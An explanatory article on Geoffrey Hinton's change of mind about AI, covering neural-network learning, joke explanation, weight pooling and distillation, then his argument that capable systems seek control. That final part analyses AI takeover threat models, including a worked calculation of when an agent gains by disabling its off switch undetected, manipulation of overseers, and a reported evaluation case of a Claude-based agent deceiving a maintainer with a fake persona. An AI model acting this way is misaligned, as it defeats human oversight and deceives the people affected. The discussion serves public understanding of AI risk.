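# Wired's 2023 interview on how Geoffrey Hinton came to fear advanced AI

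## The interview and what changed Hinton's mind

In May 2023, soon after Geoffrey Hinton left Google, the technology magazine Wired published "What Really Made Geoffrey Hinton Into an AI Doomer" by the journalist Will Knight. "Doomer" is slang for someone who expects artificial intelligence (AI) to end in catastrophe. Hinton had spent half a century building the kind of AI that now runs chatbots, and within a few months he came to fear it. The text of the article was not available, so this account relies on Hinton's own talks and interviews and on reports from other outlets.

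Hinton, a computer scientist born in London in 1947, took his first degree in experimental psychology and began a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh in 1972. He wanted to build machines modeled on the brain, which was an unpopular idea. According to Time's 2023 profile, *Geoffrey Hinton*, his thesis adviser urged him every week to try something else, and every week he asked for another six months. In 2012 he and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual image recognition contest, and dominated it. Google bought their company, and Hinton worked at Google half-time from 2013 to 2023. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often described as computing's Nobel, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In 2024 he and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that, according to the citation on the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton*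 page, made machine learning with neural networks possible.

### How neural networks learn

A neural network is a program in which many simple units, loosely resembling brain cells, pass numbers to one another. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the strength of the connection that carried it, adds up the results and sends on a number of its own. These adjustable connection strengths, called weights, hold what the network has learned. A new network starts with random weights and gives useless answers. Learning means changing the weights until the answers improve.

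The hard part is knowing which weights to change. Backpropagation is the method that works out how each weight contributed to an error, so that all of them can change at once. Suppose a network looks at a photograph of a cat and gives "cat" a probability of only 10%. The method starts from that error and works backwards through the layers of units. For every weight it calculates a slope, meaning how fast the error would grow if that weight rose slightly. Each weight then takes a small step against its slope:

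new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

After many rounds of this on many examples, the network recognises cats, although nobody has written rules for what a cat looks like. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made the method famous. Hinton has credited David Rumelhart with the basic idea, and other researchers had published forerunners of it in the 1970s.

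A large language model, the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. The error here is the gap between the model's prediction and the text that came next. Words are not numbers, as the University of Toronto's *How Large Language Models Work* points out to students, so a network has to turn them into numbers first. It learns how to do this from the same prediction errors, without being given the words' meanings. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, admits he had assumed that people would have to build those meanings into a machine by hand. He quotes a 2018 lecture in which Hinton said that a system works much better if people put in "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever" and let it acquire its own.

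### What he believed before, and when he stopped

For most of his career, Hinton thought the brain was a better machine than artificial neural networks. He saw the networks as feeble imitations that would improve as they came to resemble the brain more closely. He said in The Spectator's *'We may be history'* (2023) that he held this view for "49 of the 50 years" he worked on them. Machines smarter than people therefore seemed a long way off to him. He had thought they were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", he told the New York Times in an interview quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). As late as 2018, he told an interviewer that AI would take over more and more routine tasks, and that he did not foresee a single machine suddenly becoming smarter than its user.

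His objections to AI in those years concerned its uses. He loathed autonomous weapons, and he had left the United States partly over military funding of research. He told The Spectator that he had "always kind of ignored" the possibility that AI might wipe out humanity.

Hinton changed his mind over the course of February 2023, in what he described to Time as a "slow eureka moment." He concluded that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and was only smaller. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. According to Time's profile, AI systems could reach that number in less than five years at the rate companies were then enlarging their models. He also shortened his forecasts. In March he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be fewer than 20 years away, and in May he told The Spectator that AI might overtake people in 20 years or in five.

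In Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, Hinton traces his change of mind to his work on the energy that AI consumes. The article says a brain runs on about 12 watts (Hinton told The Spectator about 30), while the computers behind a chatbot draw enough electricity for a town. He tried to design AI that learned more like a brain and used far less power. It used less power but performed worse. Ordinary digital models could take in far more data and pass what they learned to thousands of other machines, an advantage explained in the next section. His brain-like version could pass on its knowledge only slowly, as a teacher does. He told Toronto Life that he had believed in the brain's superiority for 50 years, and "I suddenly decided I was wrong."

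When a brain-inspired method loses to backpropagation, it shows that the method is inferior, but it is only weak evidence that brains are worse at learning, because the brain may well use a better method that nobody has found. The point about passing on knowledge is stronger, because two people cannot swap connection strengths, whatever method their brains use to learn.

### Leaving Google

The New York Times broke the news of Hinton's departure from Google on 1 May 2023. CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers* reported that he had left the week before. Hinton corrected the Times on Twitter on the day its article appeared, in a post that Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) reproduces. He wrote that the article implied he had left to criticise Google, but that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having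 to think about the effect on the company. He added that Google had "acted very responsibly".

He gave The Spectator a fuller and more ordinary list of reasons for leaving Google. At 75 he was finding technical work harder because it requires remembering many fine details. He wanted to say good things about Google, and people would believe them more readily from an outsider. He also said that anyone who works for an organisation censors himself a little, even if nobody asks him to. Google had offered him a policy role, but he declined it. He told Time that he was a scientist and had never been much good at policy.

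The correction affects how to read the warnings that followed, since Hinton was not exposing misconduct at a particular firm. He praised Google for holding back the chatbots it had built, and said it could no longer do so once Microsoft had backed OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that, two days after the New York Times article, Hinton explained his departure partly by his age and partly by his new view of how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. His case therefore depends on claims about the technology, which people outside Google can examine as well as he can.

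### The joke

Hinton repeatedly cites one piece of evidence when he explains his fears. Drawing on the Wired interview, Confino (2024) reports in the Fortune article *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man of alarm* that Hinton became alarmed when a chatbot could accurately explain why a joke he had made up was funny.

Hinton told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, that he had long treated the ability to explain why a joke is funny as a criterion of real understanding. In one old joke, a man asks a librarian for books about paranoia, and the librarian whispers, "They're right behind you." Explaining the joke requires noticing that the reply tells the man where the books are and also confirms the fear he wants to read about. That takes some knowledge of libraries, of paranoia and of what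 the man will think when he hears the whisper. But this joke would make a poor test, because it has been going round for years and a language model may have read an explanation of it. A model could not have read an explanation of a joke that Hinton had only just invented.

His accounts of the episode vary somewhat. He told The Spectator that the system was PaLM, a large language model from Google, and that its ability to explain a joke "shocked" him. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* describes a public conversation with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li in which he named PaLM again. In the Toronto Life article, he gave the jokes to ChatGPT, along with brain-teasers that it solved. These accounts don't really conflict, since he may well have tried several systems, but they suggest that "the joke" stands for several experiences more than for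 one decisive experiment.

The dates also suggest that the joke explanations alone did not change Hinton's mind. Google published PaLM's explanations in April 2022, about ten months before February 2023, when Hinton says his mind changed. Google's researchers wrote the jokes themselves, so that none would already be on the web, and asked the model to explain each one (The Next Web, 2022). If good explanations had been enough to alarm Hinton, he could have been alarmed that spring. He told Kantrowitz that it took a combination of two things, and in the conversation with Li he paired the joke with his realisation of how well digital networks share what they learn. Most likely, the jokes persuaded him that the models understood language, and the sharing persuaded him that they would overtake people. Fortune's summary, which treats the joke as the impetus, is too simple.

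### Does explaining a joke take understanding?

Hinton's belief that language models understand what they read goes back to a tiny language model that he built in 1985 and described in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986). R&D World reports that he described it to a conference audience as "a theory of how people learn what words mean". He did not intend it as a language technology.

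Two theories of meaning competed at the time. One held that a word's meaning is a set of features, such as "animate", "furry" and "smaller than a dog" for "cat". Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky teach in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* that this explains why some words resemble others. The other theory held that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words in sentences. The University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, which summarises a talk Hinton gave in June 2025, presents the 1985 model as a way to combine the two.

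The model worked on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with a vocabulary of a few dozen words. Every sentence had three parts: a person, a relation such as "father" or "husband", and a second person. The network received the first two parts and predicted the third. The names started as arbitrary symbols. One set of weights turned each symbol into a pattern of activity across a small number of features. Further weights let the features of the person and the relation interact to produce the features of the answer, and from those a name. When the name was wrong, backpropagation adjusted all of these weights, including those that determined the features.

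Suppose that one feature comes to represent a person's generation and another the person's family. "Father" can then work as an instruction to go up one generation and stay in the same family, which might count as learning its meaning. The instruction applies even to people whose fathers were never named in the network's training sentences. The features exist only because they help to predict relations, so the two theories of meaning describe different aspects of one mechanism. The model did complete sentences it had not seen before, although it stored no sentences. Even on this small task, however, later researchers found that it generalised poorly when many of the facts were missing from its training.

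Hinton regards today's large language models as descendants of this network, with vastly more words, features and layers of interaction. He also calls them the best available model of how people understand language, because they work and the rival school of symbolic AI, which held that people understand sentences by applying explicit rules to symbols, never produced a working system. That failure is evidence against the symbolic theory, but it is much weaker evidence about how people understand language, since two systems can handle language equally well by different means. It is also hard to generalize from the 1985 network to the large models. That network was so small that Hinton could look at its features and see what they stood for, while Wright stresses that it is very hard to work out what is going on inside a modern model.

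The best-known statement of the opposing view comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, which called language models "stochastic parrots". They argued that such a model strings words together according to how words have tended to combine, without any reference to what they mean. On this view, a chatbot that explains a joke has produced the kind of text that tends to follow a request to explain one, and the reader supplies the understanding.

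Both sides accept that the models learn by predicting text, but they disagree about what good prediction requires. If "parrot" means a system that repeats stored sentences, the 1985 network was more than a parrot, because it gave correct answers that appeared in none of its training sentences. That result does not refute a more careful version of the parrot view, which is that a network might learn exactly how "father" is used with other words and still have no connection to any actual father. Whether such a network understands the word depends partly on how one defines "understand", and experiments with jokes cannot settle the definition.

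The model could not have recalled an explanation of the invented joke, because none existed, but it may have applied a familiar pattern. A model that has read thousands of explanations of puns may recognise a new pun as another of the same type and give the standard explanation. The Next Web quotes Google's researchers as conceding that their own jokes shared "abstract premises with existing jokes", such as wordplay and reversed expectations. Hinton could fairly reply that people learn to get jokes in much the same way, and that correctly applying a general pattern to a new case is a large part of what people mean by understanding.

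A stricter test would be to change one word so that the joke no longer works, and then ask the system to explain it again. A system that understands the joke should detect that it is no longer funny, whereas one that only recognises the form of a joke will probably explain it anyway. A single success also doesn't show how often the explanations fail. In the conversation with Li, Hinton said that AI was still terrible at telling jokes, especially at punchlines, although he expected that to change.

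Other evidence from the same period broadly supports him. The Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models questions that psychologists use to test whether someone can work out what another person believes. Wright reports that GPT-3, a model from 2020, answered 40% of them correctly and that GPT-4, from 2023, answered 95%, although nobody had designed the ability into either. The librarian joke requires the same ability, and neither the joke nor Kosinski's test shows how a model reached its answers, but a few lucky examples can't easily explain such a steep rise.

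Hinton's claim about understanding is also separate from any claim about consciousness. Confino notes that he has been careful to say in public that AI is not self-aware as people are, and the abstract of his July 2023 lecture, *Two Paths to Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023), treats subjective experience as a further and contentious issue. His fear does not require resolving that issue, nor does it strictly require the full claim about understanding. A system that can deal competently with unfamiliar problems can compete with people at the things they use intelligence for, whether or not it understands anything.

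## How digital copies pool what they learn, and why brains cannot

Hinton explained the other half of his change of mind, about how digital networks share what they learn, in a public lecture in Cambridge on 25 May 2023. His abstract, on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's page for the *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), compares a learning machine built on digital hardware with one built on analog hardware, like a brain. Hinton argues that the digital machine uses far more energy but probably learns far more, mainly because identical copies of it can pool their knowledge.

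### Two kinds of hardware

Engineers designed digital computers to follow a program's instructions exactly. Every machine has to give the same answer, so its circuits must keep each 0 clearly apart from each 1, which takes precise manufacture and a lot of energy. Because of this precision, a neural network stored as a file of weights behaves the same way on any computer that can execute the instructions. If a fire destroys the computer, anyone with a copy of the file can restore the network, which is why Hinton calls such a network immortal.

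A learning machine could do without this exactness and use the physics of its circuits for arithmetic. Suppose a voltage stands for a unit's activity, and the conductance of a component (how easily current passes through it) stands for a weight. The current through the component is then the product of the two, and currents that meet in a wire add together. This takes very little power. But no two analog components behave exactly alike, and the network learns weights that suit its own components, so those weights would be useless in another machine. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge dies with the hardware.

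Brains are mortal in this sense. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton said that seeing every connection strength in another person's brain would not help him, because his own neurons work slightly differently and have different connections. Backpropagation is also hard to use on analog hardware, because it needs an accurate model of how each component responds. Hinton described an alternative in the lecture but acknowledged that no learning procedure yet found for analog hardware scales up nearly as well as backpropagation.

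Training a large digital model takes a lot of energy. Meta (2024) reports in its model card for Llama 3.1 that training the largest version took about 31 million chip-hours on chips that draw up to 700 watts each, or roughly 22 gigawatt-hours. A brain running on 30 watts, the higher of the two figures in the previous section, uses about 5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, which is about 4,000 times less. Hinton told an MIT panel in October 2023 that digital intelligence is probably the better form but needs too much energy to have evolved, so people had to build it (transcribed in CBMM, 2023).

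### Pooling by averaging

Digital copies are identical networks with the same weights running on different machines. During training each copy reads different data and works out how it would change every weight. The copies then combine these proposals, and all of them make the same average change. For a single weight the rule is:

w ← w − η (1/N) Σ gᵢ

Here w is the weight, the arrow means "becomes", and N is the number of copies. Copy i calculates the slope gᵢ from its own data, Σ means adding up the slopes from all the copies, and η (the Greek letter eta) is the step size. This is the rule from the previous section with an average slope in place of a single one.

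Suppose two copies share a weight of 0.50 and η is 0.1. The first copy finds a slope of −0.4, so on its own it would raise the weight by 0.04. The second finds a slope of +0.1 and would lower the weight by 0.01. The average of the two changes is +0.015, so both copies move to 0.515. Each copy's weight now reflects data that only the other has seen. Copies of a large network do this for all their weights at once and then start on the next batch of data.

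Hinton gave his own explanation at the EmTech Digital conference in May 2023, in a talk transcribed in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*. He said that with 10,000 copies, the network processes 10,000 times as much data as one copy could. He compared a doctor who has seen a thousand patients, and may have met only one case of a rare disease, with a doctor who has seen 100 million and has met enough cases to notice patterns in it.

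Pooling was routine engineering at Google by 2015, eight years before it alarmed Hinton. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes how Google trained an image recognition network on 100 million labelled pictures. Many replicas worked on different batches and sent their slopes to a central server, which sent back updated weights. Even so, training took about six months. Hinton changed his opinion of what pooling meant in 2023, once the networks that used it could hold a conversation.

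### Teaching by imitation

A mortal machine can pass on its knowledge only as a teacher does, by having a younger machine mimic its outputs. In the lecture, Hinton called education "a slow and painful process". The equivalent for digital networks is distillation, training one network to imitate another's outputs without copying its weights. The 2015 paper gives the method its name and explains why it works better than one might expect.

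A network that recognises images gives a probability to every possible label, including the wrong ones. A picture of a BMW might have a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far tinier chance of being a carrot. Those small numbers contain much of what the network knows about which things resemble each other, but they are so close to zero that a student network would hardly notice them. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften the probabilities with this formula:

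qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

The probability of label i is qᵢ, and zᵢ is the raw score the network gives that label. The sum runs over all the labels, and T is a number called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the scores are 8 for BMW, 2 for garbage truck and −2 for carrot. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At a temperature of 4, they become 77%, 17% and 6%. The student can then easily learn that a BMW looks more like a truck than like a carrot.

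The authors tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one that learned from the correct labels alone made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another test, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against 3s, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probability of being a 3 that the large network gave to images of other digits.

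Imitation need not be slow or painful, at least for networks. The student network closed about nine-tenths of the gap. Human teaching is so laborious partly because a teacher says one word at a time and doesn't give the probability of every other word she might have said.

Different wiring is also an obstacle, as *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed. The researchers gave a language model a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model on the rest. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The transfer generally failed when the two models were built from different base models. The paper also proves that if a student model starts from the same weights as its teacher did, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher's outputs will not move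 the student's weights further from the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

That result supports Hinton's point about people, who never start from the same weights and so could not pick up such hidden signals from one another. It also makes his distinction between sharing weights and teaching less clear, because related models can pass on some of what is in their weights, including quirks nobody wanted to share, through ordinary-looking output.

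### How large is the advantage?

Computers often store each weight in 16 bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1), so one exchange between copies with a trillion weights involves 16 trillion bits. Hinton estimates that a sentence contains perhaps 100 bits of information. On these figures, one exchange carries as many bits as 160 billion sentences.

Hinton's estimates of how much better digital copies are at sharing information vary. In a June 2025 podcast transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that people manage about 10 bits a second and digital copies trillions, which makes the copies "billions of times better". In his abstract for a lecture earlier that month, on the University of Bristol page, the figure is "millions of times". In an excerpt on CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he counts about a trillion bits for a trillion connections, or one bit per weight, which would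 be worth 10 billion sentences.

The lowest of these is probably nearest the truth, because most of the bits in an exchange aren't new knowledge. Copies that read similar text propose similar changes, and much of the rest is noise from the particular examples each copy saw. Networks also have limited capacity. Morris and colleagues estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per weight, which would be 3.6 trillion bits for a trillion weights. If training such a model took 100,000 exchanges (a round number for illustration), the copies would retain an average of only 36 million bits from each, the content of 360,000 sentences. That is several hundred thousand times lower than the raw figure, though it is only a rough guide because the estimate of bits per weight comes from much smaller models.

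Counting bits also understates how much a sentence can convey. A doctor who hears that a drug damages the liver may change how she treats hundreds of patients, because she can interpret a short message using everything she already knows. Even so, people have nothing like the copies' ability to combine thousands of separate experiences in one step.

### More knowledge in fewer connections

Hinton's second argument is about how well digital networks and brains learn, apart from any sharing. *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reports that in May 2023 he estimated that the network behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections. The brain has 100 trillion. Yet he said that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. At EmTech Digital, according to Brown, he said a thousand times more.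 He concluded that backpropagation may be a much better learning algorithm than the brain's. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, and nobody has a good way to count what a person knows, so these figures are impressions more than measurements.

Hinton has also suggested how a network with few connections could hold so much knowledge. When he asked GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, it replied that both are chain reactions on very different scales of time and energy. The heap produces heat faster as it gets hotter, and the bomb produces neutrons faster as their number grows. Hinton argues that a network with few connections has to compress what it learns, and that storing the idea of a chain reaction once, with notes on how each case differs, takes less room than storing every case separately.

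The weakness of the argument is that the two systems face different problems, as Hinton himself has explained. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the biggest models have about a trillion connections but trillions of examples, so they must fit a lot of experience into relatively few connections. A person lives for about two billion seconds and has many more connections than that. Mounk's *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying that backpropagation is very good in the model's situation, and that the brain may use a different algorithm because its situation is the opposite. If so, the models' breadth of knowledge shows that backpropagation is better at absorbing large amounts of text, but not that it is better in general.

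Nobody can compare the two algorithms directly, either. In a February 2026 conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said researchers still don't know how a brain determines whether to strengthen or weaken a connection.

Children need far less data than language models. Warstadt and colleagues, who organised the *BabyLM Challenge* (2023) to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child is exposed to under 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, according to the model card, which is on the order of 100,000 times as much.

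Hinton answered on the MIT panel that people had been comparing an MIT undergraduate, who has years of learning behind her, with an untrained network. A trained large language model can also pick up a new task from a few examples, and he saw much less difference between it and the student. This is a fair point about new tasks, but it doesn't explain why the model needed so much more text than the student to reach that stage.

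Some of that need for data may come from how companies train models rather than from backpropagation itself. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues tested how well a model could do with 200 million tokens and unlimited computing power. By repeating the data, preventing the network from memorising it and combining several networks, they matched the standard approach with about a fifth of the data. They then distilled the group of networks into a single smaller one that kept most of the gain. Models trained with backpropagation can evidently learn from less data than they usually do, though a fivefold saving is small compared with a 100,000-fold gap.

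### The limits of pooling

At EmTech Digital, Hinton said that whenever one copy learns anything, all the others know it. This describes training well, but not millions of people talking to a chatbot, because a conversation normally doesn't change the model's weights. The model can use what a user tells it while the text remains in its context. A company may later train on some of the conversations, but until then other copies learn nothing from them. The quick learning that Hinton cited on the MIT panel to defend the models is this temporary kind. Copies can pool only the slower learning that changes their weights.

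Researchers call their attempts to close this gap continual learning. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then update its weights from them. It later answered 47% of questions about such passages correctly without access to the text, compared with 33.5% when it had trained on the passages alone. But as updates accumulated, the model did worse on earlier passages. A chatbot that learned from every user would need a remedy for this forgetting and protection against users who teach it falsehoods.

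Even in training, averaging works only while the copies' weights stay similar. If two networks learn separately, unit 1 may detect cats and unit 2 cars in one network, while the positions are reversed in the other. Both networks work well, but averaging their weights gives two units that each detect a mixture of cats and cars.

Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025) that copies that start out identical can train separately for many steps before they combine their changes. The copies also exchanged only part of the network at a time and sent each number in 4 bits. The resulting models, with billions of weights, performed about as well as models trained the usual way, and the connection between the machines needed roughly a hundredth of the capacity. This weakens Hinton's emphasis on bandwidth, since most of it is unnecessary, but supports his point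 that copies can pool their learning, because even copies in distant data centres can do so over ordinary links.

Adding copies also helps less and less. Each copy's slope is a noisy estimate of the best direction, and averaging N independent estimates reduces the noise only by the square root of N, so 100 copies reduce it tenfold and 10,000 copies a hundredfold. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues found in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) that once the noise is small compared with the slope, more data at each step is mostly wasted. So although 10,000 copies see 10,000 times as much data, as Hinton says, they learn less than 10,000 times as fast.

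### How soon is "soon"?

Hinton ends the Cambridge abstract by predicting that digital computation, which is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biology, may soon be much more intelligent than people. He repeated the wording that autumn in the abstract of another talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023). Pooling supports the claim about knowledge much better than the claim about intelligence, because a network can absorb every textbook and still reason badly about a problem that appears in none of them. At EmTech Digital, Hinton said that reasoning was the area where people were still ahead.

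Hinton has given several estimates of when superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might arrive. Analytics India Magazine reports that in 2023 he replaced his old estimate of 30 to 50 years with one of 5 to 20. The University of Oxford (2024) reported that in his Romanes Lecture there in February 2024, he said he had once thought it might take up to a century but now expected it much sooner. In June 2025 his guess was 10 to 20 years, though he said it could be sooner or as much as 50 years away. The 2023 range runs from 2028 to 2043 and the 2025 range from 2035 to 2045, so his forecast had, if anything, become slightly later. One reason he gave for doubt was that training on human data might keep a model from becoming much smarter than humans.

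Progress since then has been fast. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025, had since reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. These are largely software tasks, so the figures don't establish that AI surpasses people at nearly everything, but they make the early end of Hinton's ranges look more plausible than it did in 2023.

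In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, had been unproved since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). If human data does limit what models can do, the limit evidently doesn't prevent them from helping to prove something no human had proved.

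Sharing between copies explains only part of this. It certainly helps make such models possible, since training Llama 3.1 took 31 million chip-hours, which would have taken a single chip about 3,500 years. Some of the time saved comes from splitting one copy across many chips rather than from pooling. But Google was already pooling in this way by 2015, so the method itself cannot account for a sudden acceleration in 2025 and 2026.

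Hinton gave Mounk a better explanation for mathematics. A program that plays chess against itself never runs out of examples, because it can learn from every game which of its moves were mistakes. Mathematics is similarly closed, so an AI can make a conjecture, try to prove it and learn from the result without any human text. Copies can divide that work and average what they learn. This pooling would speed up the process, but the new knowledge would come from the attempts at proof.

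## Why Hinton expects a smarter system to seek control

A machine can be far better than people at mathematics without endangering them, so Hinton needs a further reason why a smarter system would act against the people who built it. The reason he gave at EmTech Digital in May 2023 relies on the idea of a subgoal, a goal that a person or machine adopts because it helps achieve another goal. For example, someone who wants to bake a cake but has no eggs adopts the subgoal of buying some.

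### The argument in four steps

1. People give AI systems their goals. This is an observation. Evolution gave people drives to avoid injury, eat and reproduce, and Hinton accepted in the talk that AI has no such built-in drives.
2. Capable systems form subgoals of their own. In 2023 this was largely a prediction. Hinton's "big worry", as Brown reports it, was that sooner or later someone would give AI this ability, though he added that some versions of ChatGPT already had it. It is now an observation, since AI agents routinely break a long task into parts.
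3. More control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system will seek it. That control is useful is an observation about goals in general. That AI systems will act on it is a prediction.
4. A system much smarter than its overseers, trained on what people have written about persuasion, can get people to act for it. The training material is a fact, but the power over people is a prediction.

If all four steps hold, the likely result is loss of control, meaning people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system.

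The third step does not need anything like ambition, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an agent completes its task 90% of the time if nobody interrupts it, but there is a 20% chance that its overseer will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If it could disable the off switch without anyone noticing, its chance would rise to 90%, whether the task was curing a disease or booking a flight. Now suppose the overseer catches such attempts with probability c and shuts the agent down at once. Disabling the switch still improves the agent's chance of success if

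(1 − c) × 0.9 > 0.72

which means that c must be below 20%. A clumsy agent would do better to leave the switch alone, while one that is good at avoiding detection would not, so the danger grows with ability. But the calculation counts nothing except success at the task. If the agent's goals also gave enough weight to staying under human control, disabling the switch would cost more than it gained. Hinton called finding a way to stop AI from ever wanting control "the research question", in a remark that Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, quotes, and said that nobody knew the answer.

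Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, reasons similarly. He writes in his September 2026 essay, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, that survival and control help achieve almost any other goal. He uses words like "seek" as shorthand. Training by trial and error produces a system that behaves as if it were pursuing whatever the training rewarded, and the argument doesn't require the system to have experiences. He also suggests that a language model might seek survival and control without working out that they are useful, because it starts by imitating human writing, which is full of people trying to survive and to control their circumstances.

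### Getting people to pull the levers

The host at EmTech Digital told Hinton that when a chatbot made him uneasy, he just closed his laptop. Hinton replied that models will have learned how to manipulate people from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. In the Coconote transcript, he compares the people being manipulated to a two-year-old who is asked whether he wants peas or cauliflower and doesn't realise he can refuse both. A system with no access to machinery could still persuade people to operate the machinery for it. *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (Hogg, 2023) reports that Hinton applied the same reasoning to the off switch in October 2023, on the television programme 60 Minutes, saying that a system could talk people out of using it.

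Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Bengio points out that flattery often earns a higher rating than the truth, so this training can reward a model for manipulating people. That is a better reason to take the prediction seriously than a model's exposure to Machiavelli, since reading about manipulation does not make anyone good at it.

There is also some evidence that agents will try to deceive people who are in their way. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a case that the researcher Paul Christiano described in Toronto in November 2026. During a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude created a second persona, posing as a user of a piece of software, to convince the software's human maintainer that its malicious request was reasonable. Human fraudsters use the same trick, so the case is not evidence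 of the overwhelming skill that Hinton predicts.

### Reducing carbon dioxide

In a September 2026 interview with the Atlantic, Hinton imagined an AI tasked with reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He said a moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). A really smart one would work out that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they would have a better world to live in, and that getting rid of them was probably not what they had in mind.

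The more intelligent machine in the example is safer only if it gives weight to what people intended when it chooses how to act. A superintelligence is unlikely to misunderstand the request, since today's chatbots can already explain why eliminating humanity would be a bad climate policy. But it could understand what people want without caring about it, just as a good tax adviser may know exactly what lawmakers intended and use that knowledge to find a way round the law. Intelligence alone doesn't make a system care about people's intentions, so that has to come from how people train it.

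Hinton told the Atlantic that a more intelligent AI might make people safer if its main concern were their well-being. At present, he said, its main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". His argument depends on this point, which he made more generally at the Toronto event when he said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. Christiano helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings, and both he and Hinton called it a temporary band-aid. The method rewards answers that people like, and a system can produce those without pursuing the goals people intended.

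Hinton may overstate how little today's models care. Training on ratings changes what they do as well as what they say, and a model that reliably refuses to help with a murder behaves, in that respect, as if it cared. Nobody has established whether such behaviour would survive in a much more capable system that detected a large advantage in dropping it.

Even a superintelligence that cared about people might not leave them in charge. Hinton said that a very benevolent one would push people aside only when its task required it, but that it would often take control anyway "because that's the way to get stuff done". Similarly, loving parents do not let a small child drive. The carbon dioxide example therefore involves two dangers. A machine could harm people, or it could look after them without asking, and preventing the first would not prevent the second.

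### Do less intelligent things ever control more intelligent ones?

Hinton often supports the argument with a comparison. He said in Toronto that there are "not many examples in nature" of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. Field also quotes him comparing human supervision of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", except that the gap in intelligence could be much greater.

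Nature does have some examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. The rabies virus, which has no intelligence, can spread through a dog's bites by interfering with the dog's nervous system and making it aggressive. It doesn't have to outwit the dog. People can control AI in a similar way, because they can change a model's weights, test it in invented situations and cut off its electricity. A baby also has a good deal of control over its mother, but only because she cares about it.

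Another weakness of the comparison with nature is that no animal designed the animals that dominate it, whereas people choose what to train an AI to do. The adult in Hinton's example is hard to supervise partly because he has wishes of his own, so the example assumes what the argument is supposed to show about AI.

The comparison still supports a narrower warning about oversight. Just as a five-year-old can't tell whether an adult's explanation is honest, people may not be able to check the work of a system that understands far more than they do. Control of the system's weights and electricity protects people only while they can tell when to use it and the system can't take it away.

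### LeCun's objection

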